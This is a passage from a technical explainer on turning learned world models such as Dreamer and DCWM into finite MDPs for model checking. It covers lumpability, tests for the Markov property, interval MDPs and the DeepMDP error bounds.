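Scannell and colleagues tested what the discrete latent state contributes by training versions of the same agent that differed in the latent state and its training loss. They compared the versions' aggregate scores on 20 tasks after 500,000 environment steps. Ten tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, including walking and running with a simulated dog and a humanoid, and ten come from Meta-World, where a robot arm opens drawers or inserts pegs.

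Learning was faster with a rounded latent state than with a continuous one, even when both versions predicted a single next state by regression. Predicting a distribution over codes improved learning further. Randomness alone does not explain the gain, since continuous versions that predicted a Gaussian or a mixture of three Gaussians sometimes learned faster on the Control Suite but did far worse on Meta-World.

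The advantage shrinks in other agents. When Scannell and colleagues put their discrete latent state into TD-MPC2, a strong agent with continuous latents, it helped somewhat on the ten Control Suite tasks and made no clear difference on the ten Meta-World tasks. Replacing DreamerV3's one-hot code with theirs brought no improvement on four tasks. Across their full set of 80 tasks, their own agent roughly matched the original TD-MPC2. Discrete latents therefore do not seem to hurt performance and sometimes improve it. But every model in these comparisons had an enormous number of possible codes, so the scores don't measure how well a model would perform with few enough codes to enumerate.

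### Counting the codes

A latent state made of $n$ variables with $m$ classes each has $m^n$ possible codes. DreamerV2 uses 32 variables with 32 classes each, which gives $32^{32} = 2^{160}$ codes, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. In DreamerV3, the number of classes grows with the network. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one sixteenth of the model dimension, which is the basic width of the network's layers. A dimension of 1,024 gives 64 classes, and 32 such variables would have about $6 \times 10^{57}$ codes.

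IRIS, a world model by Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, encodes each image as 16 tokens from a learned codebook of 512 and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of the next image. Each image therefore has $512^{16} = 2^{144}$ possible token combinations.

Van den Oord and colleagues compressed images from DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment, into only three codes, each taking one of 512 values. The reconstructions kept the room layout and nearby walls but not the exact textures.

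| Model | Code | Possible codes | What else the next code depends on, besides the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE for DeepMind Lab | 3 variables, 512 values | $1.3 \times 10^{8}$ | not applicable: encodes single images |
| IRIS | 16 tokens, 512 values | $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ | tokens and actions of earlier steps |
| DreamerV2 | 32 variables, 32 values | $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ | real-valued recurrent vector |
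| DCWM | 512 dimensions, 15 values | $1.4 \times 10^{602}$ | nothing |
| DCWM for dog and humanoid | 1,024 dimensions, 15 values | $2.1 \times 10^{1204}$ | nothing |

Only the code for single images is close to a size that a model checker could enumerate. The state spaces of the others would not fit in any computer's memory, even at one bit per state and without storing transitions.

A neural network stores these transitions compactly. For DCWM, it outputs $512 \times 15 = 7{,}680$ probabilities per step instead of $15^{512}$. But a model checker would need to expand the transitions into a table or find simple rules behind them, and the network's weights don't provide such rules.

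### Memory outside the code

In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the code $z_t$ is only part of the Markov state $(h_t, z_t)$. The code may repeat some of what $h_t$ contains, but the loss doesn't require it to, because the predictor, decoder and actor all receive $h_t$ as well.

Suppose a robot passes a sign showing which of two doors is safe, then enters a corridor where it can't see the sign. The recurrent vector still records the sign, but the code in the corridor may be the same whichever door is safe. A trained actor that reads both the vector and the code always opens the correct door. If an engineer records its behaviour and builds a table over codes alone, the data contain "left" only when left was safe and "right" only when right was safe, so both actions get a failure probability of zero. The checker then reports that every policy is safe, although a policy that reads only the code opens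 the wrong door half the time if the two signs are equally common.

A transformer such as the one in IRIS reads tokens from earlier steps instead of keeping a recurrent vector. A fixed window of tokens and actions can serve as a finite Markov state, but the number of possible states is very large. Ten images with 16 tokens each have $2^{1440}$ combinations, about $10^{433}$, even without the actions. Replacing Dreamer's recurrent network with a transformer also makes the model read earlier steps instead of keeping a recurrent vector. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, names TransDreamer and STORM as models that make this replacement.

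DCWM's predictor receives only the code and the action, so its simulated process is Markov by design. The environment may still depend on something the code omits, in which case the predictor learns an average over the training data.

When DCWM's agent plans, however, it replaces the random next code with the probability-weighted average of all codes, to reduce noise. If a drone will pass a post on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) with equal probability, the average is 0, where it would hit the post. The average also need not be one of the codes. Scannell and colleagues found that averaging works well with their grid, whose codes have an order. With a learned codebook, averaging worked better on one task and drawing a code at random worked better on another.

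The planner also starts its search from the previous time step's solution, so its action depends on more than the current code, which makes it unsuitable as a latent policy. An engineer could instead analyze the agent's second network, which maps the code directly to an action. Holding this policy fixed would also remove the need to discretize the robots' actions, which are real-valued vectors with up to 38 dimensions (for the dog).

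### How training affects the probabilities

Some of the choices that stabilize Dreamer's training distort its transition probabilities, which a model checker treats as exact. To prevent infinite losses, DreamerV3 mixes every class distribution from the encoder network and the dynamics predictor with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution. Suppose there are 32 variables with 32 classes each, and the predictor's network gives one class of each variable probability 1. Mixing lowers each of these probabilities to about 0.9903, so the chance that all 32 variables take the predicted class is $0.9903^{32} \approx 0.73$. In about 27 per cent of steps, at least one variable takes a different class.

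Mixing in a uniform distribution also makes every code possible after every step. If even one code is unsafe, a checker will always find that the system can become unsafe. The table also has no zeros, so the checker can't save memory by skipping them. The engineer can leave out the uniform part when computing the table, although the network was trained with it.

The training loss also leaves some prediction error uncorrected. DreamerV3 stops reducing the KL divergence between encoder and predictor once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). This keeps the model from making its codes easy to predict by removing information from them. Suppose the next class of some variable is fixed, and the encoder gives it probability 0.99 while the predictor gives it only 0.37. If the two agree on everything else, the divergence is about 0.93 nats, so the loss does not correct the predictor, even though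 the total variation distance is 0.62.

Predicting each variable separately causes a further distortion. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) identifies this as a potential limitation of Dreamer-like models. Suppose two binary variables are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 0.5. Separate predictions give probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations, so half of the probability goes to combinations that never occur. If one variable records that a robot is in the doorway and the other that the door is open, a checker would find states where the robot is in the doorway and the door is closed. Hafner and colleagues reduce the problem in DreamerV3 by training the codes to be predictable, since separate predictions lose no correlation between variables that $h_t$ already determines. DCWM also outputs a separate distribution for each of its 512 dimensions.

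### Attaching labels to codes

Like clusters, codes come without labels, so an engineer has to attach them. Dreamer predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, so an engineer could label states with a low probability of continuing as "ended" and use the predicted reward to separate success from failure. This works only for events that end an episode or change the reward. For other events, the engineer can train a classifier on the codes or on the decoder's reconstructed images.

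A classifier can't recover information that the latent state leaves out. DreamerV2 did badly on the game Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect the ball was the reason. The ball occupies a single pixel, so omitting it barely increases reconstruction error. If the code doesn't represent the ball, states labeled "ball lost" and states without that label can share a code.

To prevent this, the engineer can append the true label to the code as an extra variable, just as clustering can split a cluster by label. Each yes-or-no label added this way at most doubles the number of codes, and the model must also learn to predict it.

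### Reducing the number of states

Scannell and colleagues tested DCWM with 8, 15, 32 and 64 codes per latent dimension and found little difference, except that overly large codebooks could slow learning. They also tested 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, and too few dimensions hurt performance only on the hard tasks. But 128 dimensions with 15 codes each still have about $10^{150}$ combinations. A model for verification would need to be much smaller, such as one with twenty binary variables, which have about a million combinations. Delgrange and colleagues train short binary codes of this kind specifically for verification.

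A model with a small codebook can still have a large state space. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair et al., 2021) uses discrete codes to represent the possible effects of an action, such as the opponent's replies in chess. Its planner searches a tree that branches over the agent's actions and these codes. With few codes, the tree has few branches at each step, which is enough for planning a limited number of moves ahead. But the positions along the branches don't form a short list of states, which is necessary for checking whether something ever happens.

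Another approach is to keep the large code space and list only the codes that occur. A million recorded steps contain at most a million distinct codes, however many are possible. But the codes must recur, because if almost every step produces a new one, the table only memorizes the sample, as with the overly fine grid of Du and colleagues.

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next sample has a code not yet on the list is the number of codes seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 5,000 codes occur only once among 100,000 independent samples, about 5 per cent of new samples will have unlisted codes. A cautious engineer might send all of these to an "unsafe" state. If each step then has a 5 per cent chance of going there, the calculated risk is at least 92 per cent after 50 steps. That is a valid upper limit on the risk in such a model, but it is almost uninformative.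 Sending each unlisted code to the nearest listed one avoids the inflated risk, but it merges states that may behave differently.

How often codes recur depends on what they record. If a code records ten irrelevant details of a scene that each switch between two appearances, such as flickering lamps, the number of codes grows by a factor of 1,024. Training a model to reconstruct images encourages it to record such details. One remedy is to leave out the reconstruction loss, which worked for DCWM. When Scannell and colleagues added this loss, it helped on none of the four tasks they tried and seriously hurt performance on the harder ones. DreamerV2, however, learned too little from predicting rewards alone. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping the latent state, performance fell on 51 of 55 games, and the average capped score dropped from 0.25 to 0.01.

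### Discrete latents in recent models

Discrete latents remain common but are not universal. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still describes DreamerV3, which has categorical latents, as a representative world model. Dreamer 4 (Hafner and two colleagues, 2025) uses continuous latents again, so building a finite MDP from it would require discretizing them first.

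Hafner et al. and Scannell et al. judge their models by the scores of agents trained or planning in them, not by checking specifications. A high score is weak evidence that the transition probabilities are accurate, since an agent can choose good actions even if the model's probabilities for rare failures are wrong. In 2026, Delgrange still described verifiable world models as a research agenda. He proposes that the agent learn its policy on the verifiable model's states while the verifier checks both the specification and the quality of the abstraction during training.

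## How merging states breaks the Markov property

A finite MDP applies the same transition probabilities to every latent vector in a cell, regardless of which cells came before. If the vectors in a cell have different futures, the sequence of cells is usually not Markov, because the earlier cells help predict which of those futures will follow.

### The condition for lumpability

Probability theorists call the merging of states lumping, and John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved when it preserves the Markov property. Take a Markov chain, such as an MDP under a fixed policy, and let $P(C' \mid s)$ be the total probability of moving from the original state $s$ into the cell $C'$. The partition into cells is lumpable if and only if, for every two cells $C$ and $C'$,

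$$P(C' \mid s) = P(C' \mid t) \quad \text{for all } s, t \text{ in } C.$$

These common values are the transition probabilities of the merged chain.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the theorem with Kemeny and Snell's model of the weather in the Land of Oz. After a sunny day, rain and snow each have probability 1/2. After rain, the probabilities are 1/4 for sun, 1/2 for rain and 1/4 for snow. After snow, they are 1/4 for sun, 1/4 for rain and 1/2 for snow. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" works because sun follows either with probability 1/4. Snow is likelier after snow than after rain, but this difference doesn't matter because both transitions stay inside the merged cell. Merging sun and rain fails because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 and rain with probability 1/4.

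Merging rain and snow works because swapping the two leaves the Oz table unchanged. Most partitions have no such symmetry, and *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that lumping typically destroys the Markov property. K-means groups vectors without using what follows them, so it could satisfy the condition only by chance.

In an MDP, the condition must hold separately for each action. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) requires two merged states to have the same reward and the same probability of entering each cell under every action. This property is also known as stochastic bisimulation. The paper also defines an approximate version, in which the rewards may differ by up to $\eta_R$ and the probabilities by up to $\eta_T$. For model checking, merged states must also have the same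 labels.

The theorem concerns strong lumpability, which means that the merged process is Markov for every starting distribution. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* defines a chain as weakly lumpable if the merged process is Markov for at least one starting distribution. Suppose a drone always starts far from a post, and a gust then pushes it with equal probability onto a path that hits the post or one that just misses it. If one cell contains both paths, the crash probability from that cell is 0.5, and knowing the earlier cells does not improve the prediction. The merged process is Markov for this start. But a drone that starts on the crashing path has a crash probability of 1, so the partition is not strongly lumpable.

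### A two-cell example

Suppose a latent state has a single coordinate $z$, which grows by 0.25 per step, and the system fails once $z$ is 1 or more. The encoder has two cells, $A = [0, 0.5)$ and $B = [0.5, 1)$. Starting from 0.1, the coordinate takes the values 0.35, 0.6, 0.85 and 1.10. The system therefore visits $A, A, B, B$ and fails at step 4.

Two of these steps begin in $A$, and one of them stays there while the other enters $B$. Two begin in $B$, and one of them stays while the other fails. Counting gives each of the four transitions a probability of 1/2. The partition is not lumpable, since 0.1 never leads directly to $B$ and 0.35 always does. The estimate of 1/2 is wrong for both, and at every step the estimated row differs from the true one by 0.5 in total variation.

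In the finite model, the system starts in $A$, moves to $B$, and then fails. At each step it makes the next move with probability $1/2$ and otherwise stays where it is, so the probability of failure within $n$ steps is the probability of at least two heads in $n$ fair coin tosses, $1 - (n+1)/2^n$.

| Failure within | Finite model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 1/2 | 0 |
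| 4 steps | 11/16 | 1 |
| 8 steps | 0.965 | 1 |

The finite model overstates the risk at two and three steps and understates it from the fourth step on, so its answer is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If the specification allows a failure probability of 0.7 within four steps, a checker would approve a system that always fails by then.

More data would not help, because the process is deterministic and a million rollouts from 0.1 give the same proportions as one. Some queries would not reveal the problem either. The finite model gives the correct probability of eventual failure, 1, and the correct expected time to failure, 4 steps, because the visit counts determine both.

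### How the table depends on the policy

If the rollouts start at 0.3 instead, with the same dynamics and cells, the coordinate goes through 0.55 and 0.8 to 1.05. The only step that begins in $A$ now enters $B$, so the estimated probability of moving from $A$ to $B$ rises from 1/2 to 1. With equal numbers of rollouts from 0.1 and 0.3, the estimate is 2/3.

In general, as Starre and colleagues show, a counted table estimates a weighted average,

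$$\sum_{s \in C} \omega(s,a)\, P(C' \mid s,a),$$

where $\omega(s,a)$ is the share of recorded uses of action $a$ in cell $C$ that began at the original state $s$. These weights depend on where the rollouts start and on the policy. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that they can also change over time under a single policy.

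Merging can also make successive samples from one cell dependent. In an example by Starre and colleagues, a cell contains two states. The first leads to cell $B$ with probability 0.6 and to cell $C$ with probability 0.4, and the second has these probabilities reversed. $B$ always leads back to the first state and $C$ to the second. Starting from the first state, the system enters $B$ on both of its first two departures with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The second departure leads to $B$ with probability 0.52 overall, so if the departures were independent, the probability would be $0.6 \times 0.52 = 0.312$. Sample-size formulas for independent draws therefore don't apply directly. Starre and colleagues prove a replacement that needs about four times as many samples, but it guarantees only that the estimate is close to the weighted average.

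To see the effect on verification, call the original action "run" and add an action "brake". Braking ends the episode safely if $z$ is below 0.75 and causes a failure otherwise. An engineer collects data starting from $z = 0.1$ with a policy that runs in $A$ and brakes in $B$. This policy always enters $B$ at 0.6 and brakes safely, so 0.6 is the only vector recorded in $B$. To fill in the missing row for "run" in $B$, the engineer returns to 0.6 and tries "run", which leads to 0.85, still in $B$.

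In the resulting table, braking in $B$ is always safe and running in $B$ always leads back to $B$. No path leads to failure, so the checker returns a maximum failure probability of zero over all policies. In fact, a policy that always runs fails at step 4, and one that tosses a coin in $B$ to choose between running and braking fails half the time.

Sampling both actions equally often at 0.6 and 0.85 produces the opposite error. Braking in $B$ then has an estimated failure probability of 1/2, and the checker assigns that risk to the policy that runs in $A$ and brakes in $B$, even though this policy never fails.

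A table estimated under one policy therefore supports claims about all policies only if the per-action lumpability condition holds or the engineer can bound how far the probabilities vary within each cell. Otherwise, a query that optimizes over all policies treats the probabilities as fixed, even though they would change with the policy.

### Testing for the Markov property

One way to test a partition is to check whether earlier cells improve predictions. An engineer compares the estimated probabilities

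$$\hat P(c_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat P(c_{t+1} \mid c_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c_t, a_t).$$

In the two-cell example without braking, the probability of failing from $B$ is 1/2, but it is 0 if the previous cell was $A$ and 1 if it was $B$. Allen and colleagues give a similar example with four states, two of which share a cell. For one action in that cell, a particular transition has probability 0.5, which rises to 1 once the previous cell and action are known.

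With many cells, most histories occur too rarely for counting to be reliable. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test that uses machine learning instead. One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action from the same information. If the process is Markov, the two models' errors are uncorrelated, so a correlation too large to be chance is evidence against the Markov property. The test assumes that the policy is fixed and uses only the current state, and that the distribution of the process does not drift over time. A small sample may not reveal a real dependence, so passing the test does not prove that the process is Markov.

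Chemists use a different test. To study how a molecule moves, they simulate it, sort its shapes into states (often with k-means) and count transitions over a fixed interval $\tau$, the lag time. The result is a Markov state model. If the merged process is Markov, the table for $n$ intervals is the $n$-th power of the table for one:

$$T(n\tau) = T(\tau)^n.$$

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. In the two-cell example, squaring the one-step table predicts that two steps after starting in $A$, the system is in $A$ with probability 1/4, in $B$ with probability 1/2 and failed with probability 1/4. In the data, it is always in $B$ after two steps. The test doesn't depend on how the states were formed, and *Deep Generative Markov State Models* (2018) describes its use for states defined by a neural encoder.

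Chemists often start with a quicker check, the implied timescale. If $\lambda(\tau)$ is an eigenvalue of the table, then

$$t(\tau) = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda(\tau)}$$

measures how slowly the corresponding pattern of movement between states fades. An eigenvalue of 0.9 at a lag of one step gives 9.5 steps. In a Markov process, the eigenvalue at a lag of two steps is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which again gives 9.5. A timescale that changes with the lag is therefore a sign that the process is not Markov.

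However, a constant timescale is not sufficient, because the eigenvectors may still depend on the lag, as *Exploration of the Misfolding Mechanism of Transthyretin Monomer* explains. In *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading*, a 480-state model of a human protein had constant timescales and correctly predicted how long the protein stayed in each state. When the researchers merged the states into seven, the timescale plot still matched, but the smaller model predicted faster movement than the simulations showed, so they used it for visualization.

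Both the history test and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test use data from one policy, so a partition can pass them when it is only weakly lumpable. In the example of the drone that a gust pushes onto one of two paths, the partition would pass both tests even though it groups states where a crash is certain with states where a miss is certain.

With a neural world model, the engineer can test the lumpability condition directly. The engineer picks two latent vectors from the same cell, applies the same action to both, draws 1,000 successors from each and compares how often the two sets enter each cell. This test would show the difference between the drone's two paths as soon as their next cells differ. But it covers only the vectors the engineer tries, and a cell usually contains infinitely many.

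### Finer cells

Using four cells of width 0.25 removes the error in the two-cell example. Each cell leads to the next with probability 1, and the last leads to failure, so the partition is lumpable. The finite model therefore correctly predicts failure at step 4 when starting from 0.1 and at step 3 when starting from 0.3.

More cells are not always better. Five cells of width 0.2 do not form a lumpable partition, because 0.1 and 0.18 are both in the first cell, but 0.1 moves to the second cell and 0.18 moves to the third. The boundaries have to separate states with different futures. A systematic way to find them is to start with the cells defined by the labels, split any cell whose states have different probabilities of entering some cell, and repeat until no cell needs splitting. In the example, $B$ splits at 0.75, because only states at or above it fail in the next step, and $A$ splits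 at 0.25. The procedure then stops with the four cells.

If the process is noisy, this procedure may never stop. Suppose each step adds 0.25 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of failing in the next step rises continuously from 0.006 at $z = 0.5$ to 0.5 at $z = 0.75$. Splitting this range in the middle leaves one cell where the probability runs from 0.006 to 0.106 and another where it runs from 0.106 to 0.5. Some variation remains in every cell however often the engineer splits them, so a finite model of such a process can satisfy the condition only approximately.

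Finer cells are also expensive in many dimensions: halving every width in a ten-dimensional latent space multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

### Longer steps and longer histories

Chemists can also choose a longer lag time. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) gives the general rule that finer states and longer lags make a better Markov model. In the two-cell example, a lag of two steps restores the Markov property, because adding 0.5 takes every point of $A$ into $B$ and every point of $B$ to failure. But the model can no longer distinguish a failure at step 3 from one at step 4.

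Longer lags are also harder to use when an agent chooses actions than in models of molecules, which have no actions. For a lag of five steps, each row of the transition table must specify the action at each step, and with four actions there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible sequences.

Alternatively, the engineer can keep the cells and add history to the abstract state. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) calls a chain $k$-lumpable if the merged process becomes Markov once the state includes the last $k$ cells. For rollouts from 0.1, two cells are enough. The first visit to $A$ leads to $A$, the pair $(A, A)$ leads to $B$, $(A, B)$ leads to $B$, and $(B, B)$ leads to failure.

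Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the history length by adding past steps until their test no longer rejects the Markov property. But with 256 clusters and four actions, a state that includes the previous cell and action has $256 \times 4 \times 256 = 262{,}144$ possible values. CASTLE avoids most of this growth by using history only where the data show it matters. Any policy computed on the larger model must also keep track of the history when it runs.

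After states are merged, predicting the next step can require an unlimited amount of history. In the four-state example of Allen and colleagues, one action can be repeated without leaving the merged cell or revealing which of its two states the system is in. After $N$ repetitions, predicting the effect of the other action requires knowing where the system was $N+1$ steps ago. Shi and colleagues explain that this is typical of partially observed processes, where no fixed number of past observations makes the state Markov.

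### Training an encoder for Markov states

Allen and colleagues train the encoder to produce Markov states instead of repairing a partition afterwards. They call an abstraction Markov if the current abstract state is enough to determine the probability of each original state in it, without any earlier history. This needs to hold only for policies that choose actions based on the abstract state.

They prove that two conditions together are sufficient.

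- The two abstract states before and after a step must reveal as much about the action as the two original states do.
- Abstract states must be as informative as original states for telling a real successor from a state drawn at random.

Each condition becomes a training loss. One network predicts the action from two consecutive abstract states. A second network predicts whether a pair of abstract states is consecutive or shuffled. The encoder trains together with both networks. The first loss is not enough by itself, because in the four-state example two consecutive cells always reveal the action, yet the merged process is not Markov.

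The losses also prevent the encoder from mapping everything to one point. A model trained only to predict its own next abstract state could do this and still make perfect predictions. These losses would penalize it because a single point contains no information about actions or about which pairs are consecutive.

Allen and colleagues first tested the method on a six-by-six grid in which the agent sees only noisy images. An agent using the trained encoder learned as well as one given its true position. But an encoder trained with only the action loss did about as well, so this experiment does not show that the second condition matters in practice. In simulated control, adding the losses to a strong image-based agent sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one.

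The method has two limits for verification. First, its abstract states are continuous vectors, and dividing them into cells can destroy the Markov property again. Second, the definition removes the dependence on history but not on the policy. Changing the policy can still change how likely each original state is within an abstract state, which changes the transition probabilities. Allen and colleagues describe bisimulation as stricter because it requires the Markov property under any policy, including policies that distinguish between states in the same cell. They consider that too restrictive for training an agent, but a checker that quantifies over all policies needs transition probabilities that are the same under every policy.

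### Probability intervals

An interval MDP can account for both variation within a cell and sampling error if each interval covers every state in the cell. In the noisy version of the example, the probability of moving directly to failure from $[0.5, 0.75)$ becomes the interval from 0.006 to 0.5. If the intervals are correct, the checker's worst and best results hold for every state in the cell, however often the sampling policy visited that state.

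These intervals differ from confidence intervals around counted frequencies. In the two-cell example, a confidence interval for the transition from $A$ to $B$ shrinks towards 1/2 as data accumulate. The true probability is 0 for some states in $A$ and 1 for others, so the interval ends up excluding both. An interval that contains the true probability for every state in $A$ must run from 0 to 1.

With two cells, all four intervals run from 0 to 1, and the resulting bounds on the probability of failure within four steps are also 0 and 1, which is correct but uninformative. The best case lets the system stay in $A$ forever, because the checker may pick a new probability at every step. A real trajectory has to leave $A$ after at most two steps, but the intervals don't include this constraint. Intervals therefore give useful bounds only when the cells are already fairly uniform, as with the four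 cells, where every interval shrinks to a single number.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) use interval MDPs to verify a trained stochastic neural policy. They assume the environment is known and deterministic. For each cell, they calculate the lowest and highest probability that the policy selects each action, and split the cell if the difference is too large. They prove that, over a fixed number of steps, the maximum failure probability in the interval MDP is at least the true one.

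The choice of cells determines how useful that bound is. For a car that must not hit the car in front within seven steps, a coarse model with 3,776 states took 29 minutes and gave an upper bound of 0.62. A finer model with 16,899 states, built from octagons instead of rectangles, took 152 minutes and gave 0.031. Both bounds are valid, but the first is too loose to be of much use. With a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could typically check only up to 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for the cars and 6 for an inverted pendulum.

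Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, come closer to discretizing a world model. They start with one neural network per action, which predicts the system's next state, and add Gaussian noise to the predictions. For each cell, they compute two linear functions that enclose the network's output, which gives a box containing every possible prediction. For every other cell, they then find the points in this box from which the noise is least and most likely to carry the system into that cell. The probabilities at these two points are the ends of the interval.

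They compute the policy with the best worst-case probability of meeting the specification, and prove that the policy's true probability of meeting it in the neural model lies between the lower and upper bounds from the interval MDP. To narrow the gap between these bounds, they split the cells that contribute most to it. For a car that must pass an obstacle, this took about 36 minutes and produced roughly 10,000 states, a fifth of what a uniform grid of the same fineness would need. The largest system, with five dimensions and networks of five hidden layers, needed about 15,000 states and two hours.

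The latent state of a Dreamer-style model has far more than five dimensions. The method also applies only to feed-forward networks, and Adams and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work.

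## Bounds on the gap between abstract and original values

Interval methods compute upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities of every cell, which so far has required a known model with few dimensions. Another approach, which takes less computation, measures the average error of the finite MDP's one-step predictions and uses it to bound the error in its values. This works even without equations for the original model, but it gives weaker guarantees for states the policy rarely visits.

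### Reward loss and transition loss

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, derived the basic bounds. They wanted to learn better representations for reinforcement learning, so their latent states are real vectors. A DeepMDP consists of an encoder $\phi$ and a simpler MDP with rewards $\bar R$ and transition probabilities $\bar P$. They compare it with the original model at each original state $s$ and action $a$:

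$$L_R(s,a) = |R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)|, \qquad L_P(s,a) = W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the encoded next state after a step in the original model. The transition loss compares this distribution with the one obtained by encoding the current state first and then taking a step in the simpler model.

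The worst-case losses, $L_R^\infty$ and $L_P^\infty$, are the largest values over all states and actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a latent policy afterwards, and let $\bar Q$ be the same quantity in the simpler model. Gelada and colleagues prove that for every state and action,

$$|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)| \le \frac{L_R^\infty + \gamma K_V L_P^\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

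where $K_V$ is a Lipschitz constant for the policy's values in the simpler model. They also show that the simpler model's optimal policy, run in the original model, falls short of the best achievable value by at most twice this amount, with $K_V$ taken for that policy.

Worst-case losses are hard to estimate because an engineer rarely has data from every region of the state space. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which $L_R$ and $L_P$ are averages over the states and actions that the policy produces in the long run. The right-hand side of the bound is the same, but it now limits only the average gap.

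An average loss also applies to only one policy, so if a model checker finds a better policy, the engineer has to run the new policy and measure the losses again. In the braking example of the previous section, the policy that collected the data never ran in cell $B$, so the false row for running in $B$ would add nothing to its transition loss.

### The Lipschitz condition

The bounds are useful only if $K_V$ is finite and not too large. Gelada and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions in the simpler model change gradually with the latent state:

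$$|\bar R(x,a) - \bar R(y,a)| \le K_R\, d(x,y), \qquad W\big(\bar P(\cdot \mid x,a), \bar P(\cdot \mid y,a)\big) \le K_P\, d(x,y),$$

with $K_P < 1/\gamma$. Two latent states at distance 1 then differ by at most $K_R$ in their immediate reward and by at most $\gamma K_P K_V$ in what follows. Solving $K_V = K_R + \gamma K_P K_V$ gives $K_V = K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. This constant is valid for the optimal policy and for any policy whose own transitions satisfy the condition.

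Gelada and colleagues call the assumption relatively strong, and the example of the drone near the post shows why. One latent vector leads to a crash, and another only 0.02 away leads to a safe flight. If the two outcomes are a distance of 1 apart, a model that predicts both correctly needs $K_P \ge 1/0.02 = 50$, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the assumption allows at most 1.11.

A finite MDP whose distinct states are all at distance 1 satisfies the condition for every possible transition table. The Wasserstein distance is then the total variation distance, which never exceeds 1, so $K_P \le 1 < 1/\gamma$. The drone's problem appears in the transition loss instead. If the two vectors share a cell and the policy visits them equally often, each vector's true transition row differs from the averaged row by 0.5.

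### Assumptions of the discrete version

Delgrange and colleagues adapted the average bounds to finite MDPs in 2021 and extended them to labels and reachability. They make three assumptions.

- The original model is ergodic, meaning that it settles into one stationary distribution under every memoryless policy. Otherwise, the bounds apply only within sets of states that the process can never leave.
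- Rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2. An engineer whose rewards run from 0 to 100 can subtract 50 and divide by 100. A bound of 0.3 on the rescaled values then means 30 in the original units.
- The encoder preserves labels.

The transition loss compares only which cells come next, so it can't replace the assumption about labels. If a cell labeled "safe" contained some failed states, the transition table could predict every next cell perfectly while the finite MDP still treated those failed states as safe.

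### Deriving the average bound

Fix a latent policy and let $\xi$ be its stationary distribution over states and actions in the original model. The average gap is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \xi}\, |Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)|.$$

In both models, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(s'), \qquad \bar Q(\phi(s),a) = \bar R(\phi(s),a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, \bar V(c').$$

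Here $s'$ is the next original state and $c'$ is the next abstract state according to the finite MDP. To compare the two, add and subtract $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, \bar V(\phi(s'))$, the finite MDP's value for the cell that the original process actually enters. The difference splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)}_{\text{reward error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}\,\bar V(\phi(s')) - \mathbb{E}\,\bar V(c')\big)}_{\text{transition error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') - \bar V(\phi(s'))\big]}_{\text{gap at the next state}}.$$

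The reward error has average size $L_R$. The transition error comes from the difference between the averages of $\bar V$ under two distributions. The duality inequality bounds this error by $\gamma K_V$ times the distance between the distributions, so its average is at most $\gamma K_V L_P$.

The gap at the next state is the quantity that the argument started with, one step later. If the current state has the stationary distribution, so does the next one, and the average gap is the same at both. Since $V$ averages $Q$ over the policy's actions, this part contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore

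$$\Delta \le L_R + \gamma K_V L_P + \gamma \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, the discounted sum of one error per step. It is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The derivation does not require the sequence of cells to be Markov. $L_P$ compares the table's row with the true row of each original state separately, so it accounts for cells that merge states with different futures. The loss is zero only if all the states that the policy visits in a cell have the same true row for the action it takes, apart from exceptions of probability zero.

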